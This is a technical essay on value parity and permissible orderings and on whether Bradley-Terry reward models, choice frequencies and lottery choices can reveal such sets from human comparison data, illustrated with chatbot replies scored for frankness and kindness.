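# Learning sets of permissible orderings from human choices and comparisons

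## Parity, permissible orderings and comparison data

Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced the idea to make sense of hard comparisons, such as Mozart against Michelangelo for creativity, or a career in accounting against one in skydiving. Most theories of choice rule out parity because they assume that if two options are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good.

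The usual way of training AI systems on human judgement makes the same assumption. People pick the better of two chatbot replies, and developers use the picks to train a reward model, a program that gives every reply a single score, so that one of any two replies scores higher or they tie. An alternative is to keep a set of rankings, each of which a person can hold without being mistaken, and let them disagree about the hard pairs. Whether a learning system could recover such a set from people's choices, and what kind of data it would need, are open questions.

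### The small-improvement argument

The case for parity begins by ruling out ties. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, has the reader imagine one career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, and fill in the details until neither seems the better career. Now add $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The legal career has improved, but it does not seem to have overtaken philosophy. In general form, with A+ for a slightly improved A, the premises are:

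1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. The second premise is that A+ is better than A, so A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and by the first premise neither is better than the other.

The second premise is easy to satisfy, because whoever sets up the comparison can enlarge an improvement that is too small to notice. In Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017), the options are a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and the improvement is a dollop of whipped cream on the pie. If one dollop falls within the eater's margin of error, Chang adds a second and a pinch of cinnamon. The first and third premises are harder to satisfy, since they are judgements about the difficult pair, and critics attribute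 such judgements to the chooser's ignorance or to the vagueness of "better". All three premises must also use the same standard of comparison (here, how the desserts taste to the eater right now), or the meaning of "better" would change partway through the argument.

Anyone with choice data could also use the argument as a test, by slightly improving one option and checking whether it now beats the other. If the two were equally good, the improved option must win. Chang notes that the statistician Leonard Savage used related premises this way in 1954 to tell preference from indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists another early version, which R. Duncan Luce presented in 1958.

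So far A and B might be incomparable. Chang adds the chaining argument to rule this out. Her series starts with Michelangelo, and each later sculptor is slightly worse than the one before in one respect. It ends with Talentlessi, a hopeless sculptor who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. If no single small step can make the difference between a comparable pair and an incomparable one, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo.

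In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", much as a heap of sand seems to remain a heap after losing any one grain. Chang limits the principle to cases in which a gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another. In other cases, a small change can affect whether one option is better than another. Suppose two people have well-being levels of 10 and 9 in one state of affairs and 9 and 10 in another, and a state counts as better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. Neither state is better than the other. But if the first person gets one more unit in the second state, the levels there become 10 and 10, and that state is better than the first.

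### Permissible orderings

Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, gives parity a more exact form. The starting point, which Rabinowicz takes over from the philosopher Joshua Gert, is that one thing is better than another if people who are familiar with both are rationally required to prefer it. Other preferences are merely permissible. Collect all the permissible orderings of a group of options and call them the permissible set. Then:

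- x is better than y if x ranks above y in every permissible ordering.
- x and y are equally good if they tie in every permissible ordering.
- x and y are on a par if x ranks above y in at least one permissible ordering and below it in at least one other.
- x and y are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap at this pair, so that neither ranks above the other and they do not tie.

Incomparability therefore requires orderings that leave some pairs unranked. Rabinowicz allows these gaps, reasoning that a person can lack any settled disposition to choose between two things and still pick one when pressed. With gaps included, there are four possible attitudes to a pair. Any non-empty combination of them might be permissible, so there are fifteen possible relations between two options. If all the permissible orderings are complete, only seven remain, and incomparability is not among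 them.

A simple example needs only complete orderings. Someone shows a chatbot a poem and asks for an opinion, and a judge scores two draft replies out of ten for frankness and for kindness. Reply A, which is useful and blunt, scores (8, 3). Reply B, which is warm and evasive, scores (3, 8). An overall score puts weight w on frankness and 1 − w on kindness. Suppose every w from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible, meaning that a person who uses any weight in that range makes no mistake.

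A then scores 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w, and B scores 8 − 5w. A scores higher only if w exceeds 0.5. Some permissible weights are above 0.5 and others are below it, so the replies are on a par.

A slightly improved version of A, A+ = (8.5, 3), scores 3 + 5.5w. It beats A at every permissible weight, so it is better than A. It beats B only if 10.5w > 5, or w > 0.476 approximately. The improvement lowers the crossing point from 0.5 to about 0.476, but B still scores higher at weights from 0.3 up to that point, so all three premises of the small-improvement argument hold. Even a reply with a perfect ten for frankness and the same 3 for kindness would lose to B at weights below about 0.417. In the other direction, frankness could fall to 5.2 and the reply would still beat B at a weight of 0.7. Parity can therefore survive large changes in the scores, whereas the smallest change in either score breaks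 a tie at a given weight.

Some comparisons come out the same way across the permissible range. A third reply, (9, 6), scores 6 + 3w. It beats A at every possible weight and B whenever w exceeds 0.25, so it is better than both. It is less kind than B, though, and at a weight of 0.2 it would lose to B by 6.6 to 7. A learner that placed the lower end of the range below 0.25 would get this pair wrong.

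As w runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the four replies pass through five orderings, and these make up the permissible set:

| Weight on frankness | Ordering, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 to just under 0.476 | (9, 6), B, A+, A |
| about 0.476 (exactly 10/21) | (9, 6), then B and A+ tied, then A |
| between 0.476 and 0.5 | (9, 6), A+, B, A |
| 0.5 | (9, 6), A+, then A and B tied |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | (9, 6), A+, A, B |

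The agreed ranking consists of the comparisons that all five orderings share. It places (9, 6) at the top and A+ above A, but does not rank B against either A or A+.

Each permissible ordering ranks all the options together, because a separate range of permissible scores for each option would lose the information that the same weight goes into every option's score. Gert uses something like separate ranges, and counts one option as better than another only if its lowest permissible value lies above the other's highest. In the example, A's scores run from 4.5 to 6.5 and A+'s from 4.65 to 6.85. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so by Gert's rule A+ is not better than A, although it scores higher at every weight. Rabinowicz makes the point with holidays. A trip to Australia with a $100 bonus is better than the same trip without it, but nobody would expect the weakest permissible preference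 for the first to exceed the strongest permissible preference for the second.

The definitions also leave out a borderline case. If the permissible weights ran from 0.5 to 0.7, A would tie with B at 0.5 and rank above it at every other weight. A would be neither better than B, nor equally good, nor on a par with it in Rabinowicz's sense. Rabinowicz suggests saying only that A is at least as good as B. A broader definition from Chang, which Rabinowicz rejects, would also count this case as parity.

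Chang and Rabinowicz disagree more deeply about what the orderings are. Chang once modelled parity with a class of legitimate utility functions, each a way of evaluating the options. Rabinowicz objects that if A and B are on a par then neither is better, so an evaluation that puts A on top is incorrect, and it is hard to see how an incorrect evaluation could be legitimate. Rabinowicz's orderings are preferences, which avoid the problem because two people can prefer opposite things without either being in error. In *Hard Choices* Chang favours a description without preferences, in which two options are on a par when the difference in value between them has some size but favours neither. Rabinowicz's version is more practical for a learner because preferences at least show up in what people choose. It also means that the members of a permissible set are not competing guesses at one correct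 ranking.

### Forced choices and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model learns from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. The contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers counted an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip and left "unable to compare" answers out of the data.

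The procedure is usually stricter with language models. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained the reward model on the resulting pairs. A strict ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the common practice as a forced choice, in which the annotator must pick one reply and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. They also prove that forcing a choice between incomparable options can make a person look irrational to a learner that assumes complete preferences, because the person may pick differently on different occasions.

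The standard way to turn such picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, still call the dominant approach. It gives each option a score r and sets the chance that a person picks A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference in scores matters. A difference of 0 gives a chance of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

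Training uses the formula to learn scores from recorded picks. For each pick, the reward model scores both replies, and the formula turns the difference into a probability for the pick that the person made. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 when the scores are level, 0.05 when the chosen reply is 3 points ahead, and 3.05 when it is 3 points behind. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen replies and lowers those of rejected ones. The picks that the current scores make least likely have the strongest effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of how good a reply is.

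The model makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number for each option determines them, only the difference between two options' numbers affects the choice, and who is answering makes no difference. Of these, the second rules out parity. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a scalar reward cannot represent two options when neither is preferable to the other and they are not equally preferable.

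The poem replies show what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose that for each choice, a rater applies a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. This is an assumption about behaviour, since parity implies nothing about how often people pick each option. Suppose also that one answer in ten is random, the error rate that Christiano and colleagues built into their model. Raters will then pick A over B 50% of the time, A+ over A 95% of the time, and A+ over B only 55% of the time.

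If the data contain only the first two pairs, the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly. It puts A and B level and A+ about 2.9 points higher, and it predicts that A+ will beat B 95% of the time. That is wrong by 40 percentage points, and nothing in the fit gives a warning. If the data contain all three pairs in equal numbers, no set of scores can match them, and the best compromise looks like this:

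| Choice | Actual share | Bradley-Terry fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 50% | 36% |
| A+ over A | 95% | 81% |
| A+ over B | 55% | 70% |

The fitted model now puts A well below B, although the raters chose between them evenly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases training finds the scores whose predicted choice frequencies are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, averaged over pairs according to how often each pair occurs in the data. The fitted scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons were collected. Allowing for the random tenth inside the model would not remove the conflict, because any single score that puts A level with B must put A+ equally far above both.

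A bad fit of this kind is evidence against the assumption that each reply has a single score, but it is not yet evidence for parity. Raters who each had one fixed weight would produce the same three percentages if their weights were spread evenly over the same range, and none of them would regard A and B as on a par.

Contested pairs are also common. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. It attributes this to the lack of a clear right answer, especially for pairs of similar outputs, which played a large role in the training data.

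Suppose a thousand forced choices between A and B split 500 to 500. The raters may be indifferent, as they would be if 0.5 were the only permissible weight and all of them used it. They may have clicked without reading, so that their choices are random error and reveal nothing about their values. They may be guessing because they don't know whether the poet wants criticism or comfort. They may disagree, with half of them firmly holding to a weight of 0.4 and the other half to 0.6. Or each of them may accept the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 and have picked one reply while regarding the other as equally permissible, which is parity. A and B get equal Bradley-Terry scores in all five cases. They would also get equal scores if all thousand raters had been allowed to answer "equally good" and had done so, because counting each such answer as half a vote for each reply gives the same total training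 penalty. Ten thousand more answers of the same kind would only make the estimate of an even split more precise. To attribute the split to parity, a learner would need to observe something else.

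## What error-free choices reveal about a set of orderings

More answers about the same pair do not help, but choices among other options might. To see how much, suppose that people never make mistakes, so whenever a person chooses from a group of options (a menu), at least one permissible ordering ranks the chosen option first among those on the menu. Suppose also that the learner eventually sees every option the person could permissibly pick from each menu. Real comparison data fall far short of this, so whatever stays hidden under these assumptions will stay hidden in real data of the same kind. In the examples that use lowercase letters, orderings have no ties, and abc means that a ranks first and c last.

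### Pairs and the agreed ranking

If every permissible ordering ranks x above y, the person always picks x from that pair. If the orderings disagree, the learner eventually sees both picks. Complete data on pairs therefore reveal only the pairwise rankings that all the orderings share.

The agreed ranking is often enough to tell parity from a tie. In *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) describe a person who picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always picks y over z. This is the small-improvement test with y as the improved version of z, and it rules out indifference, so they conclude that the person is probably indecisive about x. Their method uses only whether a person ever picks an option, which they warn is crude. It can classify someone who picks x over y 99 times in 100 as indifferent, although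 a strict preference with an occasional slip is a more natural explanation.

However, the agreed ranking leaves out much of the information in a permissible set. For example, one permissible set might contain only abc and cba, and another might contain all six orderings of a, b and c. In both sets the orderings disagree about every pair, so the learner sees both picks from every pair and the agreed ranking is empty. But b is a permissible first choice from {a, b, c} only with the second set, because neither abc nor cba puts b first.

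The same thing happens with the two poem replies, the blunt A = (8, 3) and the evasive B = (3, 8), when the weight on frankness can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Add a lukewarm reply C = (5, 5), which scores 5 at every weight. Leaving out the weights at which two replies tie, the orderings are:

| Weight on frankness | Ordering, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | B, C, A |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | B, A, C |
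| 0.5 to 0.6 | A, B, C |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | A, C, B |

C beats A at some permissible weights and beats B at others, so it is on a par with each of them. But C never comes first, because the better of A and B always scores at least 5.5. A chatbot that stored only the agreed ranking would have no basis for ruling out C.

This argument assumes that a permissible pick must come first in some permissible ordering. One could instead allow people to pick any option as long as the agreed ranking places nothing else on the menu above it. C would then be a permissible pick. Under this rule, people's choices would depend only on the agreed ranking, so no amount of choice data would reveal the orderings behind it.

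### The fewest orderings that fit

A learner might want to store an agreed ranking as a short list of orderings. The ranking's order dimension is the smallest number of orderings whose shared comparisons give exactly that ranking. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller introduced the concept in 1941. If the agreed ranking is empty, two orderings are enough for any number of options, because an ordering and its reverse share no comparisons. Two are also enough for the poem replies. Each reply's score changes at a constant rate with the weight, so a reply that scores higher than another at both 0.3 and 0.7 also scores higher at every weight in between.

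Other rankings need more orderings. Take six options, x1, x2, x3, y1, y2 and y3, and let each y be better than the two x's with different numbers but on a par with the x that shares its number. Some permissible ordering must then put x1 above y1, and likewise for the other two numbers. No single ordering can do this for two numbers. If an ordering put x1 above y1 and x2 above y2, x1 would end up above itself, because y1 must be above x2 and y2 must be above x1. So this ranking needs at least three orderings, and the same pattern with ten numbers needs at least ten.

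Finding the minimum is hard in general. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, learn several reward scores at once and treat one option as better only if it scores higher on all of them. The fewest scores that can represent a finite ranking in this way is its order dimension. Drago and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Mihalis Yannakakis that even deciding whether three scores are enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They avoid the problem by assuming that the designer knows the number of objectives.

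Only the shortest list is hard to find. A list that fits can easily be built by including, for each pair that the agreed ranking leaves open, one ordering that puts the first option above the second and another that puts the second above the first. The shortest list would also be a poor guide to what a person finds permissible. If all six orderings of a, b and c are permissible, abc and cba are a shortest list that fits the pairwise data, but neither puts b first.

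### Choices from larger menus

With larger menus, the learner can check whether any set of orderings could produce the choices at all. The relevant condition is path independence, which the economist Charles Plott introduced. Write C(X) for the options that the person might pick from menu X. Path independence requires that

C(X ∪ Y) = C(C(X) ∪ Y).

A choice rule is path independent if drawing up a shortlist from one part of a menu and then choosing from the shortlist and the rest gives the same possible picks as choosing from the whole menu at once. By the Aizerman-Malishevski theorem, which Danilov and Koshevoy prove in *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, a choice rule that always picks something is path independent if and only if it collects the top items of some set of orderings.

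Path independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions combined, which *Choice functions on posets* (Danilov, 2021) calls heredity and outcast. Heredity requires that if a person might pick an option from a menu, they might also pick it from any subset of that menu that contains it. Outcast requires that removing options the person would never pick from a menu doesn't change which of the others they might pick. Suppose someone might pick either a or b when only those two are available, but picks only a when c is also available. Removing c, which they would never pick from the three, makes b a possible choice. This violates outcast, so no set of orderings can produce this pattern.

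*Choice and Market Design* (2021) proves the theorem by building the largest set of orderings that fits the person's choices. Each ordering starts with an option that the person might pick from the full menu, followed by one that they might pick from what remains, and so on until nothing is left. The set contains every ordering that can be built this way.

Heredity guarantees that these orderings produce only picks that the person might make. If an ordering puts x ahead of everything else on a small menu, then all of that menu was still available when x went onto the list. The person might have picked x from all the items available at that point, so they might pick it from the small menu too.

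Outcast guarantees that the list covers every pick the person might make. If they might pick x from menu S, we can build an ordering that puts x ahead of the rest of S. We start with the full menu and keep writing down and removing possible picks from outside S until every remaining possible pick is in S. By outcast, removing the other options outside S doesn't change the possible picks, so x is one of them and can come next in the ordering.

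If a person's set contains only abc and cba, they might pick a or c from the full menu. With a removed, they might pick b or c, which gives abc and acb. With c removed, they might pick a or b, which gives cab and cba. The method therefore returns four orderings, although the person uses only two. Any set that fits the choices can contain only orderings from these four, because an ordering's first item must be a possible pick from the full menu, its second a possible pick from the remaining items, and so on. But the choices do not show which of the four the person accepts.

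Danilov and Koshevoy describe the extra orderings as a kind of convex closure. A combination of two orderings takes some options in order from one, then some from the other, switching any number of times and skipping any option already taken. Taking a from abc, then c from cba, and then b gives acb. Choices from every menu reveal the set of orderings together with all such combinations, but not always which orderings were in the original set.

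Replacing a, b and c with A, C and B gives the four orderings in the table of poem replies. So someone who accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 has the same possible picks from every menu of A, B and C as someone who insists on taking a side and accepts only 0.35 and 0.65.

Larger menus do show when the agreed ranking is missing something. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) gives the extra condition, property gamma, under which a path-independent person chooses as if by a single transitive ranking. If the person might pick the same option from each of two menus, they must also be willing to pick it from the two menus combined. Choices involving the lukewarm reply C violate gamma because the person might pick C from {A, C} and from {B, C}, but not from {A, B, C}.

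### Choice frequencies

So far the learner has recorded only which options a person might pick, but it could also count how often they pick each one. The usual framework for this is the random utility model, which H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced around 1960. In this model, the person makes each choice by drawing an ordering according to fixed probabilities and picking its top item. These probabilities are an extra assumption, like the raters' evenly spread weights earlier.

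With three options, the choice frequencies determine the probability of every ordering. For example, b ranks above a in bac, bca and cba, and comes first overall only in bac and bca. So the probability of cba is the chance that the person picks b from {a, b} minus the chance that they pick b from {a, b, c}. If the person uses abc and cba equally often, this is 50% − 0% = 50%. If they use abc, acb, cab and cba equally often, it is 25% − 0% = 25%. The frequencies therefore distinguish these two sets, even though both allow the same picks from every menu.

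The method breaks down at four options. The standard example is due to Peter Fishburn, and Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, works through it in detail. To give it some content, suppose that replies a and b are well written while c and d are sloppy, and that a and c are frank while b and d are kind. Now compare two people:

- The consistent person uses abcd half the time and badc half the time. They always put good writing first, and they prefer the frank reply at both levels of quality or the kind reply at both.
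- The crossed person uses abdc half the time and bacd half the time. Whenever they prefer the frank reply among the well-written ones, they prefer the kind reply among the sloppy ones, and vice versa.

Their choice frequencies are the same on all eleven menus of two or more replies:

| Menu | Picks of either person |
| --- | --- |
| {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d} | a half the time, b half the time |
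| {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d} | always a |
| {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, c, d} | always b |
| {c, d} | c half the time, d half the time |

The two people share no orderings, so the learner cannot be certain that the person uses any particular ordering. The two differ in how they would choose between c and d on an occasion when they would pick a over b. The consistent person would pick c, and the crossed person would pick d. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) therefore suggests collecting data on joint choices across several menus. This requires two answers from the same draw, and it is not obvious how to get them from someone who may draw a new ordering for every question. It is easier if each annotator has one fixed ordering and the data record who gave which answer.

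Turansick shows that the probabilities are not unique exactly when the person uses two orderings that have the same group of options at the top but differ both in how they arrange that group and in how they arrange the options below it. In Fishburn's example, the shared group is {a, b}. Swapping the lower halves of abcd and badc gives abdc and bacd. The choice from any menu that contains a or b depends only on the upper halves, and the choice from {c, d} depends only on the lower halves, so the swap does not change any choice frequency.

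The proof treats each ordering as a path that starts at the full menu and removes the best remaining option at each step. Choice frequencies determine the total probability of the orderings that include each step. When two paths meet at the same set of remaining options and later separate, the frequencies do not determine which earlier steps belong to the same ordering as which later steps.

Turansick proves that, with complete data on every menu, a learner can identify which orderings are in the permissible set (those with positive probability) only if it can also identify the probabilities themselves. With four or more options, the probabilities are never unique if every ordering has positive probability, so more than one set of orderings fits the data. This ambiguity affects even ordinary-looking choice frequencies, including all data that exactly fit the Luce model, which extends the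 Bradley-Terry model from pairs to larger menus.

The learner can restore uniqueness by ruling out some orderings in advance, but it has to rule out many. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025), show that choice frequencies always identify the probabilities only if the learner allows at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 orderings of n options. This limit is 18 of the 24 orderings of four options, 50 of the 120 orderings of five, and 1,794 of the 362,880 orderings of nine.

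One reasonable restriction is single crossing, which Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu proposed in 2017. The learner lines up the options in advance, and the orderings must form a sequence in which, once an option ranks above one that comes after it in the line, it stays above it in every later ordering. The poem replies have this property because, as the weight on frankness rises, the relatively frank replies overtake the relatively kind ones and stay ahead. Someone who knows that a is franker than b and c franker than d, and who trusts that only the weight on frankness varies, can conclude that Fishburn's chooser is the consistent person. But the conclusion depends on that background knowledge, since the frequencies fit the crossed person equally well.

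### Lotteries

Another remedy is to let people choose between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of reply a and a 50% chance of reply c. In expected utility theory, a person values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A single choice can then depend on how the person ranks a against b and c against d at the same time, which choices from the separate menus did not reveal.

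Suppose that in each ordering the four replies have utilities 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, from best to worst, and offer both of Fishburn's choosers these two lotteries:

| Ordering in use | 50% a, 50% c | 30% a, 30% b, 20% c, 20% d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| abcd (consistent) | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| badc (consistent) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| abdc (crossed) | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| bacd (crossed) | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The consistent person takes the lottery between a and c half the time. The crossed person never does.

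*Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006) proves the general result that if a person draws a utility function at random and maximises expected utility, the choice frequencies over all menus of lotteries uniquely determine the distribution of utility functions. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes that needs only choices between pairs of lotteries. The proof sets the utility of the worst prize to 0 and of the best to 1, and starts from a lottery that gives every prize some chance. Shifting a little probability from some prizes to others improves this lottery if a certain weighted sum of the utilities is above a threshold, and makes it worse if the sum is below. The learner can find the distribution of that sum by varying the threshold, and the distribution of every such sum by also varying the direction of the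 shift. These distributions determine the joint distribution of all the utilities, by the Cramér-Wold theorem.

The proof needs exact frequencies for an unlimited number of comparisons, many of them between nearly identical lotteries. It also relies on expected utility theory, which people often violate, so Lin tests whether the result holds in other models. It holds in a model of disappointment aversion, where outcomes below a lottery's overall value count differently from those above it. It also holds for weighted expected utility, which distorts the probability of each prize by a fixed factor, but only if there are three prizes. With four or more, different distributions can again produce the same choices. In the broader class that contains both models, Lin finds a geometric version of Fishburn's example even with three prizes.

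Even where the result holds, it identifies only the utility functions a person uses, and the permissible set may contain others. Someone who accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 but always acts on 0.6 out of habit produces the same choice frequencies as someone who thinks only 0.6 is correct. For parity, this seems a more serious limitation than the mathematical ones, because a person can regard a utility function as permissible without ever acting on it.

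### Sets with gaps

Lotteries are also useful without frequencies. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) starts from a person's preferences between lotteries and allows some pairs to have no ranking. If the preferences meet the other standard requirements of expected utility theory, they can be represented by a set of utility functions. The person weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q. The preferences are therefore an agreed ranking, with utility functions in place of orderings.

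The set is unique only up to convex closure. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change any comparison. Neither does expanding the set to include an average of two functions already in it, because if both rank p at least as high as q, so does their average. In the poem example, a reply's score at a weight of 0.5 is the average of its scores at 0.35 and 0.65. Comparing replies, or lotteries over replies, therefore cannot show whether a person accepts the whole range from 0.35 to 0.65 or only its two ends.

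Choices from a menu of three options can reveal gaps in the set of permissible weights. Suppose the menu contains A, B and a compromise D = (6, 6), which scores 6 at every weight. B beats D at weights below 0.4 and A beats D at weights above 0.6, so D comes first only between them. Someone who accepts the whole range of weights might pick any of the three, but someone who accepts only 0.35 and 0.65 will never pick D, even though D is on a par with both A and B in pairwise comparisons. Changing D to (5.6, 5.6) narrows the range in which it comes first to weights between 0.48 and 0.52. With enough choices from menus like these, a learner could check one small range of weights after another for gaps.

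Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed a theory of choice functions for such cases. In their theory, a person may pick an option if it maximises expected utility for at least one member of a set of probabilities and utilities, which need not be convex. They show that when only the probabilities vary, any two different sets of probabilities permit different choices from some menu, whatever their shape.

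For the poem replies, the method requires the learner to set each option's frankness and kindness precisely. The learner must also establish that a person would never pick D. If the person clicked D even once by mistake, the learner would take a gap in the permissible set to be part of the set.

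## Parity, random error, ignorance and vagueness

An even split between A and B fits several explanations, but they make different predictions about what happens when one of the replies gets better. To leave disagreement between people out of it, suppose that one person answers every question many times and forgets each answer before giving the next. The candidates are then:

- Indifference: 0.5 is the only permissible weight on frankness.
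- Random error: the person has one score for each reply, but slips and inattention disturb every answer, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- Ignorance: one weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is correct, and the person doesn't know which.
- Vagueness: the meaning of "better reply" is too loose to single out one weight in that range.
- Parity: every weight in the range is permissible.

The table applies these to A+ = (8.5, 3) and to the frankest possible version, (10, 3). At a weight of 0.5, A+ scores 0.25 more than A, and the frankest version scores 1 more than A. In the random-error row, one point of score equals one point in the Bradley-Terry model.

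| Explanation | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B | (10, 3) over B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | any split | always | always | always |
| Random error | 50% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 73.1% |
| Ignorance, maximising expected score | any split | always | always | always |
| Parity or vagueness, drawing a weight evenly for each choice | 50% | always | 56.0% | 70.8% |

### Shares of orderings as choice probabilities

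The last row needs a rule for turning a set of orderings into choice frequencies. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, supply a candidate. They propose that two options can be more or less close to having a definite ranking. For example, it is hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. It is a little easier to favour Einstein over Chopin, easier again to favour him over Schumann, and he was clearly a greater genius than Salieri. They measure this closeness by the share of permissible orderings that rank one option above the other. If the share is just below 1, they call the first option "almost better" than the second.

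When every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 counts equally, A+ ranks above B at weights above 10/21, so its share is

(0.7 − 0.476) / 0.4 = 0.560.

Hájek and Rabinowicz do not offer this as a prediction about behaviour. They let some orderings count for more than others, according to how reasonably each balances the relevant criteria. They point out that these weights look like a probability distribution but measure how much consideration the orderings deserve. Reading 56.0% as a choice probability therefore means also assuming a random utility model in which the chance of drawing each ordering equals its share.

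The share also does not distinguish parity from a tie. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that an ordering with a tie should count half as much as one that ranks the option higher. Two equally good options then get a share of 0.5, and so do A and B when they are on a par.

With the added assumption, parity predicts that A+ beats B 56.0% of the time. A Bradley-Terry chooser for whom A and B are equal, and A+ is 0.25 better, picks A+ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.25)), or 56.2%. The unrounded figures differ by 0.00265. Suppose a researcher wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard formula for the number of answers gives

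(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.56 × 0.44 / 0.00265² ≈ 275,000.

At four seconds per answer, that would mean answering one question repeatedly for about 300 hours without a break. A bigger improvement makes the predictions easier to tell apart. For (10, 3) against B, the predictions are 70.8% and 73.1%, and it would take about 3,100 answers to distinguish them.

Both calculations assume that the researcher already knows the gaps between the Bradley-Terry scores, but a learner has to estimate them from the same answers. If A+ is 0.239 ahead of B instead of 0.25, the Bradley-Terry model also gives 56.0%, so no number of answers about this pair can distinguish the two explanations.

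Comparing A+ with A distinguishes parity from random error much better. Under parity, the chooser always picks A+. The Bradley-Terry chooser picks it only 56.2% of the time, and has only about a 0.3% chance of picking it ten times in a row. A few dozen answers about an obvious improvement are therefore more informative than hundreds of thousands about the hard pair.

Drawing orderings at random can also produce cycles that no single score could produce. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with four options and three permissible orderings, 3214, 2143 and 1432. A person who draws one of these with equal chances picks 2 over 1, 3 over 2 and 4 over 3 two-thirds of the time, but always picks 1 over 4. In the Bradley-Terry model, the first three results would require the scores to rise from option 1 to option 4, so option 4 would usually beat option 1. Adding options to the pattern makes the cycle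 more extreme. With eleven, each option beats the one before it 90% of the time, and the last still always loses to the first.

A cycle like this in one person's answers would be good evidence against a single score with Bradley-Terry errors. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incomplete and intransitive preferences together in its data on choice under uncertainty. The poem replies cannot produce such a cycle, because only one weight varies, and it varies evenly, so the reply that wins more often always scores higher at the middle weight of 0.5.

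### Errors that depend on the pair

The comparison of A+ with A refutes only a crude theory of random error, in which people make mistakes equally often on easy and hard questions with the same gap in score. In a more realistic theory, people make few mistakes when one reply is better in some respect and worse in none, but many when they must trade one quality against another.

The forced-choice theorem of Benavoli and colleagues shows how close this comes to parity. They consider a rational person with two utility functions, such as frankness and kindness, who must choose between options that the two functions rank differently. The person combines the functions using a weight that varies from one choice to the next. The weight follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean t and a strength s that keeps it near the mean. When s is large,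 the chance of picking x over y is approximately

Φ( (ν(x) − ν(y)) / σ(x, y) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ν is the combined score at the average weight t. The remaining term, σ(x, y), is the size of the apparent error:

σ(x, y) = τ × |(difference in frankness) − (difference in kindness)|, with τ² = t(1 − t)/s.

An observer would see someone who has a single score for each option and makes random errors. The errors are largest when one option is franker but less kind than the other, because the two differences then have opposite signs and their sizes add up.

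For the poem replies, setting t to 0.5 and giving the weights the same standard deviation as an even draw from 0.3 to 0.7 makes τ about 0.115. A+ is 0.25 ahead of both A and B. Against A, the apparent error is only about 0.06, and A+ wins more than 99.99% of the time. Against B, the apparent error is about 1.21, and A+ wins 58.2% of the time. This is higher than the 56.0% under the even draw because a bell-shaped distribution puts more weights near the middle.

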